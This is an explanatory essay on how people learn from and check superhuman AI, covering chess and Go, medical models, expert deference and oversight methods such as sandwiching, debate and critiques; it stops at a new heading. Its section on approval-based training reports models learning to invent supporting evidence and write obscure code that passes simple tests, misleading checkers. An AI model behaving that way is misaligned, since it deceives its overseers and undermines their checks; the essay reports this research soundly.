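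In one puzzle, the grandmaster moves a bishop to the square e3, a natural move towards the centre. AlphaZero instead puts the bishop on g5, where Black can chase it away by advancing a pawn to h6. The bishop then retreats to e3. The position is the same as after the grandmaster's move, with Black to play, except that Black has had a free pawn move.

In AlphaZero's evaluation, the free pawn move to h6 harms Black because it weakens the squares around Black's king. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which is nine points of material for six by the usual count. White stands better after this sacrifice if the pawn is on h6, but would be losing if it were still on h7.

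In the test, each grandmaster first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's answers to the same puzzles and the continuations it had planned, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. They saw 36 to 48 puzzles each, counting the repeats.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
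| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

The 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, gives the last score as 44%, which is seven out of 16.

All four improved, and their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. If studying had no effect and each person was equally likely to do better or worse, all four would improve about 6% of the time. Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but that error looks too small, because the usual formula gives at least 0.3 for this mix of results. The gain is still more than luck would normally produce, but the evidence is considerably weaker than the published error implies.

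The cause of the gain is also unclear. After seeing a dozen strange answers, a grandmaster might start looking for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think players at this level are less prone to it because they routinely look for non-obvious ideas. A control group of grandmasters who studied random positions from AlphaZero's games before taking the same final test could have helped test this, but the researchers made that comparison only for the student program.

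The study also counted an answer as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move. A grandmaster got no credit for finding a different but equally good move, and would have scored well just by learning to predict AlphaZero's moves. A better test would be to have the grandmasters play the positions out against strong opponents and score the results.

Even if the grandmasters did learn the concepts, nobody can yet say exactly what they learned. In another puzzle for the same concept as the bishop move, White prepares to sacrifice a pawn in front of its own king. Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't immediately clear what the two plans have in common. The grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four. A person may therefore be able to learn part of an idea from examples before anyone can put it into words, as people often do with human coaches.

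### How professional Go players changed

Go professionals have learned from machines on a much larger scale, though the evidence doesn't come from a controlled experiment. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, taking up to the first 60 moves of each game. The study used the Go program KataGo to compare each move's chance of winning with that of the program's preferred move. The quality of professionals' moves changed little from 1950 until AlphaGo's victory in 2016, then rose sharply.

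Players also began to depart earlier from previously played sequences. Before AlphaGo, these novel moves were clearly worse than familiar ones, by 0.61 points on the study's quality index, but the difference later shrank to about 0.09. Scientific American reported that novel moves had become better than known ones on average, but the study's regression, which controls for the player and the stage of the game, implies only that they had become nearly as good.

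Professionals might just have memorised the machine's moves. Shin and colleagues found three signs that memory can't explain everything:

- Quality also rose among the 60% or so of moves that differed from the program's first choice.
- It rose between moves 21 and 50, although 99% of games had become unique by move 21.
- It rose in replies to an opponent who had just departed from the program's recommendations, when a memorised sequence would no longer apply.

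None of these rules out memory completely, since a player could have memorised the program's second choice or a familiar local shape. But together they make it likely that professionals learned something they could apply in new positions.

In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) analysed the first 30 moves of nearly 25,000 games from 2015 to 2019. Before strong programs were available, the average move reduced a player's chance of winning by 2.47 percentage points compared with the best move. Afterwards this loss was about 30% smaller. Players also made a third fewer serious errors, and their worst mistake in each game was less severe.

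Players under 27 improved more than older ones. Weaker professionals gained only slightly more than the best, with the loss per move falling by up to 49% in the bottom fifth and up to 45% in the top tenth. The improvement was larger in China and South Korea than in Japan, where interest in AlphaGo had been lower. Crazy Stone, an older program weaker than professionals, had produced no detectable improvement when it came out in 2015. Extra practice against a computer therefore does not fully explain the improvement, and the newer program's superior strength probably mattered.

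Choi and colleagues didn't know which players used the programs or how much, so they had no clean control group. Like Shin and colleagues, they also measured quality with a Go program, and a player who copies a program's habits will look better by that measure even if some of the habits are bad. Results against human opponents are a useful check on this. Younger players' win rate against older ones rose from 53.1% to 58.5%, though some of that rise is expected as young players mature and older ones decline. After adjusting for ranking and other factors, the estimated gain was 2.4 percentage points.

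#### Why the gains came late

Professional Go players could study AlphaGo's games against Lee Sedol as soon as the match ended in March 2016, but they didn't improve immediately. The essayist Henrik Karlsson dates their improvement to about 18 months later, when an open-source program called Leela Zero appeared. Choi and colleagues date its start to February 2017, when an earlier program, Leela, adopted a method similar to AlphaGo's, but they agree that Leela Zero had a substantial effect when it followed later that year.

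On either date, professionals seem to have learned less from watching a superhuman player than from being able to consult one. These programs display several candidate moves, the chance of winning after each and the likely continuation. A player can enter a position from a past game, try a different move and see how the program would respond. A commenter on Karlsson's essay describes the professional Michael Redmond following the program's suggestions through many variations and relating them to similar positions.

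The dates can't prove that access made the difference, because new ideas also take time to absorb. But if it did, the chess experiment may have underestimated what grandmasters could learn, since they had limited time and couldn't ask AlphaZero why their own moves were worse. Schut and colleagues suggest adding such an exchange to future experiments.

### Better openings, and fewer of them

Professionals adopted many of the same moves. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) examines the first eight moves in a corner of the board, for which Go has a large traditional repertoire. For 15 years, the four most popular patterns had made up 8% to 13% of the total. After strong programs became available, their share rose to as much as 37%. One pattern that professionals had almost never played soon accounted for 18.7%. The chance that two randomly chosen corners had the same pattern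 rose from about 0.5% to 5%.

These results are compatible with Shin and colleagues' finding of greater novelty, because a pattern can be new to Go when the first few players try it and standard a year later. Both datasets end in 2021, so they don't show whether players have kept finding new ideas since then.

The strongest professionals converged the most on the same opening patterns. By 2021, ten patterns made up 66.8% of those begun by the top tenth of players and 52.6% of those begun by the bottom tenth. *The dual edges of AI* argues that a program can't explain why a pattern is good, so learning from it takes the skill to work out what to do next. This is consistent with the finding that weaker professionals gained slightly more, because adopting a program's openings is different from making less damaging mistakes.

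By 2026 some Go players thought the convergence on AI moves had gone too far. *AI Is Rewiring How the World's Best Go Players Think*, an article by Michelle Kim in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that professionals now train to reproduce AI moves as closely as they can, even when they don't understand the reasoning. In passages reproduced by Fanatical Futurist (2026), many players say that the first 50 moves of a game are often identical to AI's suggestions. Former world number one Ke Jie complained in 2021 that the repeated openings were painful to watch. Lee Sedol compares the practice to copying from an answer key and says it is no longer art.

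Matching AI's choice on roughly 40% of moves isn't evidence that a Go player is copying it, because many good moves are obvious to any professional. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* reports that the top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, matches AI's choice over 37% of the time. In Shin and colleagues' data, about 40% of all professional moves matched KataGo's choice, even though most of the period they covered came before AlphaGo. The two figures may cover different stages of the game, so they aren't directly comparable. The sudden rise of openings that nobody used to play is much better evidence of copying.

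Convergence isn't necessarily a loss of knowledge, because if an opening is better, it makes sense for everyone to play it. *The dual edges of AI* also finds that professionals now spend less time on standard patterns and more on the later stages, where preparation is less useful. But players who all learn from similar programs may share those programs' mistakes. KataGo's weakness against the ring attack went unnoticed for years, and a misjudged opening could likewise spread through the profession unnoticed.

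Copying can also fail because the best move for a machine may not be the best for a person. A move might give a program a 60% chance of winning and a human only 50%, because the human can't find the precise follow-up. A simpler move that gives both a 55% chance would be better for the human.

Shin Jin-seo's 2026 match against KataGo may be an example. KataGo gave him a two-stone handicap, which Lantz describes in *go lives* as roughly one extra move at the start. Shin lost the first game and won the next two. The website Live in the Future quotes him, without giving a source, as saying afterwards that copying AI moves had led to easy losses, and that building a position in one's own style was far more important.

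The match was meant to show that people can learn to play better with AI's help, according to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026). The match is weak evidence for that. Shin Jin-seo also had extra thinking time, and the organisers chose the conditions to make the chances about equal. If they succeeded, each side had about a 50% chance of winning at least two games out of three. Nobody knows how a champion from before AlphaGo would have done under the same conditions.

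### Learning from medical and biological models

In medicine, researchers can check what they extract from a model against patients' outcomes or a laboratory experiment. In the closest parallel to the grandmaster study, researchers at Google trained a model to predict colon cancer patients' survival from images of tumour tissue, then grouped the image patches to see what the model associated with high risk. One group showed clusters of tumour cells next to fat.

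In 2023 Vincenzo L'Imperio and colleagues tested whether pathologists could use this feature themselves. Two pathologists examined slides from 258 patients in Italy and found the feature in 120. Those patients died at a rate about 55% higher than the others, after allowing for the stage of the cancer, with a plausible range of 7% to 125%. The pathologists agreed 90% of the time on whether the feature was widespread.

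This is better evidence of teaching than the chess result in one respect, because the test was how long patients lived, not whether the pathologists agreed with the model. But the knowledge was less foreign. Pathologists already considered whether a tumour had spread into the surrounding fat when staging it, so what they learned from the model was a refinement of something they knew. The study used old cases and didn't test whether the extra information would improve treatment.

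Felix Wong, James Collins and colleagues used a similar approach to look for antibiotics, also in 2023. They tested about 39,000 compounds in the laboratory for activity against the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* and trained neural networks on the results. They then used the networks to predict the activity of 12 million other compounds. To find out why a compound scored well, they used a tree search, related to AlphaZero's, that removed parts of the molecule until only a small fragment with a high predicted score remained.

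Researchers tested 283 compounds, and those containing chemical fragments that a model had linked to antibiotic activity were more likely to work. One new structural class killed drug-resistant *S. aureus* and reduced infections in mice. A fragment is more useful to chemists than a list of promising compounds, because they can design variations on it. But it doesn't explain how the compounds kill bacteria, so the researchers had to investigate that with further experiments. A compound that works in mice also needs much more testing before it can be approved as a drug.

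A more recent example has had less testing. In January 2026 the interpretability company Goodfire reported on a model that detects Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in the blood. The company found that the model relied heavily on the fragments' lengths, which researchers had not previously used as a sign of the disease. The pattern might reflect the disease itself or some other difference between the patients and the healthy volunteers, such as how laboratories handled their blood. Researchers can distinguish between these explanations by measuring fragment lengths in new groups of patients, but not by examining the model more closely.

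## Checking advice the checker could not have produced

Researchers who suspect that a model has learned a false pattern can collect new data to check. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to have an operation usually can't, and has to decide whether to believe the answer. People have always had this problem with human experts, and philosophers worked on it long before chatbots existed.

### The novice and the expert

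Hardwig (1985) explains in *Epistemic Dependence* that a layperson's dependence on experts can be almost total. The layperson hasn't done the research behind an expert's claim and may be unable to do it, judge whether the expert did it well, or even understand it. Hardwig struggled so badly with first-year calculus that he doubted he could ever obtain the evidence for relativity, yet he believed the theory and thought it was rational to believe it. Nobody has time to check everything, and a person who insisted on it would end up with cruder beliefs than one who deferred to experts.

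To defer rationally, a layperson needs some reason to think that the expert has good reasons. Hardwig thought that asking questions would expose only the more obvious frauds, and that consulting other experts would only make the layperson depend on more people. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) is more hopeful, and lists five things a novice can use when two experts disagree: their arguments, how many other experts agree with each, their credentials, their interests and their track records. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues that philosophers should abandon the problem in this form, but the list is still useful for comparing an AI adviser with a human one.

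Novices can rarely tell whether an expert's premises are true, but they can watch two experts argue. If one answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, the first probably knows more. Goldman warns that quick, polished answers are poor signs of knowledge, since a coached witness can give them too. Language models write fluently about nearly everything, including subjects they get wrong. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, adds that AI systems lack the hesitation and self-doubt that can reveal when a human is struggling. Current chatbots do express doubt, so that claim is too strong, but they can also be confidently wrong.

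A novice can test a model's advice in ways few human experts would put up with, such as asking the same question in ten fresh conversations or asking the model to argue the opposite case. If the answers to the repeated question conflict, the model is probably guessing. Consistent answers are weaker evidence that the model is right, because it can make the same mistake every time.

Agreement among experts matters only if they reach their views at least partly independently. Suppose a novice thinks a claim is as likely true as false, and an expert who is right 80% of the time endorses it. The claim is now 80% likely to be true. If a second, equally reliable and independent expert agrees, the odds rise from 4:1 to 16:1, a probability of 94%. But if the second expert would have repeated the first one's opinion whether it was true or false, the probability stays at 80%. Coady, in *When experts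 disagree*, accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea but denies that Goldman's principle about dependent opinions holds in general.

Two answers from the same model are clearly not independent. Asking models from two companies is better, but their errors also overlap. In 2025 Elliot Kim, Nikhil Garg and colleagues compared hundreds of language models and found that on one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two doctors' opinions are also less independent than they look if both doctors consulted the same chatbot.

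Passing a professional examination is weaker evidence of wider competence in an AI system than in a person. A medical degree is evidence of much more than the examination covered, because people who can pass have usually learned a lot of related things. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) attributes patients' trust in doctors to their training, experience and knowledge, and notes that many people now give chatbots similar authority for tasks such as summarising consultations and assessing job applications. A model's score on a medical examination supports trust in its answers to similar questions, but much less trust in its other answers.

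As for interests, Goldman cites a review of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of the studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Lange points out that an AI system has no career to protect. But the company that trains it has interests, and any slant in the system reaches all its users at once.

Goldman thinks a track record may be the novice's best evidence of expertise. Few people can calculate when an eclipse will happen, but anyone standing in the right place can see whether the sky goes dark on the predicted day. An adviser who is repeatedly right about such things must know something, even if the novice has no idea how. This method suits AI very well because testers can give a model thousands of cases, which a juror cannot do with an expert witness. But companies replace their models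 every few months, so a good record may belong to an earlier version. A record also covers only the kinds of cases that produced it, as users of the Go program KataGo discovered when amateurs learned to beat it.

Marchal, Chan and colleagues at Google put similar weight on performance in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026). They argue that trust in an AI adviser should depend on its demonstrated competence, on whether others can show it to be wrong, and on the intellectual virtues it shows in its behavior. Novices will find the virtues hardest to assess.

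#### How far to defer

Some philosophers argue that once a system has a good record, people should replace their own judgement with its verdict. Suppose the system is right 90% of the time and you are right 70% of the time. If you follow your own view whenever you disagree with the system, you will be right 70% of the time, the same as if you had never consulted it.

Lange thinks this goes too far, because a person who stops weighing evidence can't notice when the system fails. He proposes deferring by default, with four exceptions:

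- the question lies outside the domain in which testers validated the system
- the system has shown bias or recurring errors
- an equally reliable person or system disagrees
- the user knows something that the system probably didn't take into account

The last exception is often the most useful, since patients know things about themselves that aren't in their records. The first is harder to apply, because a novice may not know where a domain ends.

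### Sandwiching

To study how well people check advice, researchers need to know the right answers while the checkers don't. Ajeya Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021) proposed a design called sandwiching. The researchers choose a task at which a model is better than one group of people but worse than a group of specialists. The first group tries to get good work out of the model without the specialists' help, and the specialists then grade the result. For example, people with no medical training might try to get a model to give sound medical advice, which doctors would see only at the end.

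*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports the first test, which used answer keys in place of the specialists. Participants answered questions with the help of an Anthropic chatbot that made frequent mistakes. Some questions came from the MMLU test. Others were about a 5,000-word story, and participants had five minutes for each of these, too little time to read the whole story.

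| Accuracy | MMLU | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Published estimate for experts | 90% | 94% |

The participants learned to trust the chatbot on single facts but not on arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. Some asked about each possible answer in a separate conversation to see whether the chatbot's responses contradicted each other. On the reading task, they asked it for quotations and then looked for them in the story.

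The results are encouraging but come from only four people per task. Bowman and colleagues removed a fifth person from each group who had outscored the model without its help. This kept the model's ability between that of the participants and that of experts, but it also removed the people the model was least likely to help. The participants also saw the right answer after every question, which real checkers don't.

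Their overconfidence is more worrying. When the researchers pooled the four participants' answers on MMLU, the group reached the maximum confidence level, 99%, on 84 questions, but only 81% of those answers were right. The group made 16 mistakes, whereas 99% accuracy would have meant about one.

Sandwiching can't directly test advice that no specialist can grade. Cotra hopes that a method that works in many domains, and for checkers of different abilities, will probably keep working when a model becomes slightly better than the best human. A commenter on the essay doubts this and compares the problem to a business owner hiring a lawyer to write a contract. The owner knows what the business needs and the lawyer knows the law, but even though people have hired lawyers for centuries, an owner who also knew the law would usually get a better contract.

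### Debate

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed a more structured method in 2018, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. The method depends on lies being harder to defend than to refute. If they are, a judge who couldn't have found the right answer may still recognise it after an opponent has attacked every weak point.

In the first experiment in "AI Safety via Debate", the judge was a program that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random, and 89% of the time when two debaters who could see the whole image took turns revealing pixels to support rival answers.

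Later studies often compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for one answer. In most versions, the researchers assign the adviser the wrong answer half the time. Julian Michael and colleagues tested both methods in 2023 with human debaters and human judges. The judges, who answered questions about a story they hadn't read, were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. Many of the consultancy errors occurred because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence, according to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026).

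In a 2024 study by Akbir Khan and colleagues, human judges who heard AI debaters were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they heard no arguments. Weaker AI judges improved from 48% to 76%. *Confirmation bias* (2025) highlights an equally important result about judges who heard a single adviser, with nobody arguing back. The stronger the adviser, the more often judges agreed with it and the less often they were right.

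These studies probably overstate how much debate would help a typical novice. The debaters could read a story that the judges couldn't, and software marked which quotations were genuine, so an honest debater could often win by quoting the right sentence. In 2024 Zachary Kenton and colleagues also tested AI judges that had all the information they needed, and debate did not consistently beat having the judge answer alone. A patient with a full pathology report is closer to the position of those judges, because they have all the words but lack the training to interpret them.

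Prior beliefs matter too. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested people with differing views on claims about Covid-19. Debate improved their accuracy by 6.9%, while a single adviser reduced it by 1.3%. Human judges got 70.1% right with debate, compared with 78.5% for AI judges prompted to imitate people with particular backgrounds and beliefs.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used scientific topics that few members of the public know about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half the judges started with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser made no significant difference. Judges chose between two answers, so random guessing would have been right about half the time.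 Debate did correct some false beliefs, but few people would want to rely on a judge who is right 58% of the time.

When the researchers asked about a related question that the debate hadn't covered, the improvement was smaller and not statistically significant. Combining several human judges' answers, with more weight on the confident judges, gave the best result, 65.3%. For AI judges, the effect of debate depended on the model. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance.

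### Critiques

In a critique, which is simpler than a debate, a model lists what is wrong with an answer and the checker examines each objection. William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2022 that people found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they had critiques written by a model. In 2024 Nat McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained a model to review computer code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers but also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and raised fewer false alarms.

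A single critique may provide most of the benefit of a debate. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. The judge's score gave right and wrong solutions equal weight. In three of five model pairings, the critic raised that score by 7 to 16 points, mostly because judges approved fewer wrong solutions. Removing the later rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

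On the other two pairings, the critic didn't help. It was hardly better than the judge at detecting errors, and the judge tended to summarise its objections instead of checking them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the explanation makes sense. The best objections are those a weak judge can test, such as a particular input on which the program gives the wrong output. If the judge can't test an objection, it has to decide whether to trust the critic as well as the original expert.

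*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes a person's checks by how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. If these rates are 20% and 10%, a false claim survives one check at most 30% of the time, and five independent checks at most about once in 400. Real checks are rarely independent, because a person who misunderstands the subject may misapply all five in the same way.

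All these methods get weaker as the gap between the checker and the AI widens. In 2025 Joshua Engels and colleagues estimated how often an overseer would succeed against a system rated 400 Elo points higher, a gap at which the weaker player in chess scores about 9%. The overseer succeeded about 52% of the time in debates but only about 10% when it had to detect a flaw planted in code.

### Training a strong model on weak judgements

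People could also use their imperfect judgements to train a stronger model, hoping that it learns what they meant and doesn't copy their mistakes. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in 2023, with a small model playing the part of the people. The small model answered a set of questions, and the researchers trained a much larger model on those answers, errors included. They then calculated how much of the larger model's ability this had brought out:

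performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The ceiling is the larger model's score when it trains on correct answers. If the supervisor scores 60% and the ceiling is 90%, a larger model that scores 80% after training on the supervisor's answers has recovered 20 of the 30 points, or 67%. By the same formula, Bowman and colleagues' participants closed about 55% of the gap between unaided people and experts on MMLU.

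The students consistently did better than their supervisors. When a model about as capable as GPT-2 taught GPT-4 on language tasks, ordinary training recovered about a quarter of the performance gap between the two models. A modified method, which encouraged the student to keep its own answer when it was confident, recovered nearly 80%. But ordinary training recovered only about 10% when the task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. That task is closer to judging advice than most of the others.

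The experiment may also be easier than the real problem. Human errors follow patterns that a strong model could learn to reproduce, whereas a small model's errors are fairly random relative to what the larger model has learned. The formula also requires the ceiling, which nobody can measure in a domain without known correct answers.

### When approval and trust mislead

A model trained on people's approval learns to win approval, which is not always the same as being right. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested this in 2024 by giving people three to ten minutes to check answers from models before and after this kind of training. The models did not get better at the tasks, but afterwards people accepted their wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 points on programming problems.

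Although nobody had asked the models to deceive anyone, they had learned to select or invent supporting evidence on the reading questions. On the programming problems, they wrote code that was harder to read and passed the simple tests people tended to try. Checkers with more time or a good critic would probably have caught more of this, but a developer who measured progress by approval alone would have thought the training was working.

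#### Specialists and automation bias

Training in a domain only partly protects people from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but the researchers deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong. Radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the least experienced classified 20% correctly and the most experienced about 45%.

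Training in the use of AI may not stop people from following its bad advice. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave six written cases, along with advice from ChatGPT, to doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI. One group received sound advice on all six cases. For the other group, the researchers put errors into the advice on three of them. Both groups were free to ignore the advice. The first group scored about 85% and the second about 73%.

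Specialists also make the opposite mistake. In another 2023 study of radiologists, Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues found that AI predictions didn't improve diagnoses on average, although the AI was more accurate than most of the participants. The radiologists gave its predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own opinions, even though both were based on the same X-ray and were often wrong together. Telling specialists to trust AI less would therefore help some and harm others.

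Specialists who care about their reputation may avoid asking AI for help, even when asking would be wise, because laypeople may rate their expertise lower for it. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) had people imagine being patients while they watched a technician perform an ultrasound scan. If the technician made a mistake, viewers thought less of the technician even when AI corrected it and the scan succeeded. They also rated a technician's expertise higher when AI monitored the scan automatically than when the technician asked it for help.

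### Do people and AI do better together?

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in a 2024 meta-analysis. On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. That difference is small but statistically significant.

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both, by about 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by about 0.54. In an experiment on fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the two together 69%. In another on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%.

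This is probably because the person usually decides when to follow the AI. Someone who knows birds can often tell which of the AI's answers to reject, but someone who can barely recognise a fake review has little basis for choosing. This is a problem for anyone checking advice they couldn't have produced, because they are by definition the weaker partner.

The type of task mattered too. Combinations showed an average loss on decisions, such as classifying images, and an average gain on creating things, such as text, although the gain could have been chance. Showing people the AI's explanation or its confidence made no significant difference. Bowman and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which simple explanations made people trust an AI too much, and teams did worse when people saw the AI's answer before trying the problem themselves. Asking for the person's judgement first is therefore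 an easy precaution.

The comparison with the better partner is demanding, because people often don't know in advance which one that is. The experiments were published between 2020 and mid-2023, so few involved chatbots like today's. Hardly any assigned some parts of the work to the AI and others to people in advance, as the Swedish mammography trial did successfully. The meta-analysis therefore gives some support to Emanuel and Khosla's view that doctors can make a strong AI's results worse, but mainly when a doctor reviews every answer.

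### Confidence carried into the next domain

An adviser with a good record in one domain may make mistakes when advising on a neighbouring one. Mars (2026), in *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems*, calls this "transitive expert error". The expert's reasoning is sound in the home domain, but the new problem only looks similar and has different causes. Familiar vocabulary triggers familiar patterns, so the expert feels no uncertainty. Thinking harder doesn't necessarily help, because the expert still thinks with the home domain's concepts.

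Mars predicts that experts in this position will do worse than novices, who at least know the situation is unfamiliar to them. The paper is theoretical and reports no new experiments. The expert accountants who struggled more than novices with a new tax law fit the prediction, but it isn't clear how common such cases are.

Mars extends the idea to AI systems that send each question to one of several specialised models or components. The system may send a question to the wrong one because it resembles another kind of question, or it may have no suitable component. For example, if an Irish tax question uses the same terms as British tax law, a component specialised in British law could produce a fluent, well-organised but wrong answer. Mars suggests consulting several components and treating any disagreement as a warning. Engineers can at least record which component a system chose, whereas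 nobody can observe a human expert choosing a mental model.

Users make a similar mistake about the system itself. In 2024 Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan collected about 19,000 examples of people seeing how a model answered one question and predicting how it would do on another. People generalised much as they would about a person, but models often didn't perform as predicted. When the stakes were high, a more capable model could do worse than a weaker one on the questions people chose to give it, because its successes had made them too confident about its other answers.

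Advice from outside the system's strong domain goes unchallenged if the system doesn't flag the change of domain and the user doesn't notice it. A doctor who has seen a chatbot make several excellent diagnoses might accept its advice on a child's drug dose without looking it up. A sensible test is to ask a few questions from the neighbouring domain that the user can already answer, though the uneven results on Humanity's First Exam show that even close variants can behave differently.

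### Which domains allow checking

Checkers have to take much more on trust in some domains than in others. They take the least on trust in mathematics and in software with a formal specification, because a proof checker such as Lean can confirm a result. People still have to check the formal statement, but that is usually much easier than finding the proof.

In the next group of domains, the outcome eventually shows whether the advice was right. Hurricane forecasts are among the easiest of these to check because the answer arrives within days and forecasters get many chances each season. Diagnosis is harder to check, and cancer screening harder still, since the benefit may take years to appear. An outcome usually comes too late to check the advice that a particular person is about to follow, but it adds to a track record that the next person can use. Track records can mislead when people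 act on the advice. If a doctor treats every patient whom a system calls high-risk, some will do well because of the treatment, and the system's warnings about them will look like false alarms.

When people can't check advice against a proof or an outcome in time, they have to rely on other specialists. This is true of most legal opinions, research plans and business reports. Specialists can catch many errors, but they often disagree about quality and may mark down work that is better than their own. Critiques and debate should be most valuable in these domains, but nearly all the evidence for them comes from questions with answer keys, because researchers need a key to measure whether the judge was right.

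Some advice can hardly be checked at all, such as political forecasts for decades ahead. Advice on whether two companies should merge is also hard to check, because nobody will see what would have happened otherwise. Human specialists have weak track records on such questions, so their agreement with the advice is little evidence that it is right. An AI system could be far better than any specialist at these questions, or merely more persuasive, and there might be no way to tell which.

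Much advice falls into several of these groups, and a checker can check each part separately. A client who can't judge a lawyer's or a chatbot's opinion as a whole can still look up whether the cited cases exist and recalculate the damages. A second lawyer, preferably one who hasn't seen the first opinion, can assess the strategy. The predicted chance of winning is harder to check, because one verdict is little evidence of whether a forecast of 70% was right. The client needs to know how often earlier cases with the same forecast were won.

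## Human skill and the control of expertise

A doctor who overrules a diagnostic program, or a lawyer who spots a chatbot's invented case, is using skill built up over years of doing the work. If a machine does the work instead, people may gradually lose the ability to check it, a loss researchers call deskilling.

### Doctors with the software switched off

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. Hospitals judge endoscopists partly by their detection rate, the share of patients in whom they find at least one adenoma. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) cites a randomised trial of 685 patients in which this rate was 54.8% with AI and 40.4% without it.

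In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied how well 19 endoscopists performed without AI after getting used to it. The doctors worked at four Polish centres that had begun using AI for some colonoscopies but not others. Before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the patients they examined without it. The two groups had 795 and 648 patients, according to HMP Global Learning Network.

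A drop of that size is unlikely to be due to chance. But the study was observational and compared different patients at different times. The effect remained after adjusting for age and sex, but the patients may have differed in other ways. Venet Osmani, who researches clinical AI, pointed out that the centres did nearly twice as many colonoscopies in the later period, counting those with AI, so the doctors may simply have been busier.

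A Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors before they used AI, while they used it and after they stopped. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
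|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse after AI than before it. For the experienced doctors, though, the result is compatible with a fall to about 23%, which would be nearly as large as the Polish one. The software also never helped these doctors, so they had little reason to depend on it. The less experienced doctors were gaining practice throughout, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

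Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when their unaided work got worse, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. The harm might therefore be a temporary lapse of attention. In an earlier experiment, doctors' eyes travelled less far when the software was on, which fits this idea.

A Japanese study gives less support to the idea that using AI erodes doctors' skills. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), by Taishi Okumura and colleagues, describes a hospital that put detection software in half of its examination rooms for three years. Adenoma detection without AI did not decline, even though AI remained in use in the other rooms. Doctors who had started with high detection rates improved further.

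None of these studies had a control group of similar doctors who never used AI. A better trial would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for a year, then test them all without it. For now, the Polish result is a good reason to measure doctors' unaided performance, but it is weak evidence that AI generally makes specialists worse.

### Learning with an AI at hand

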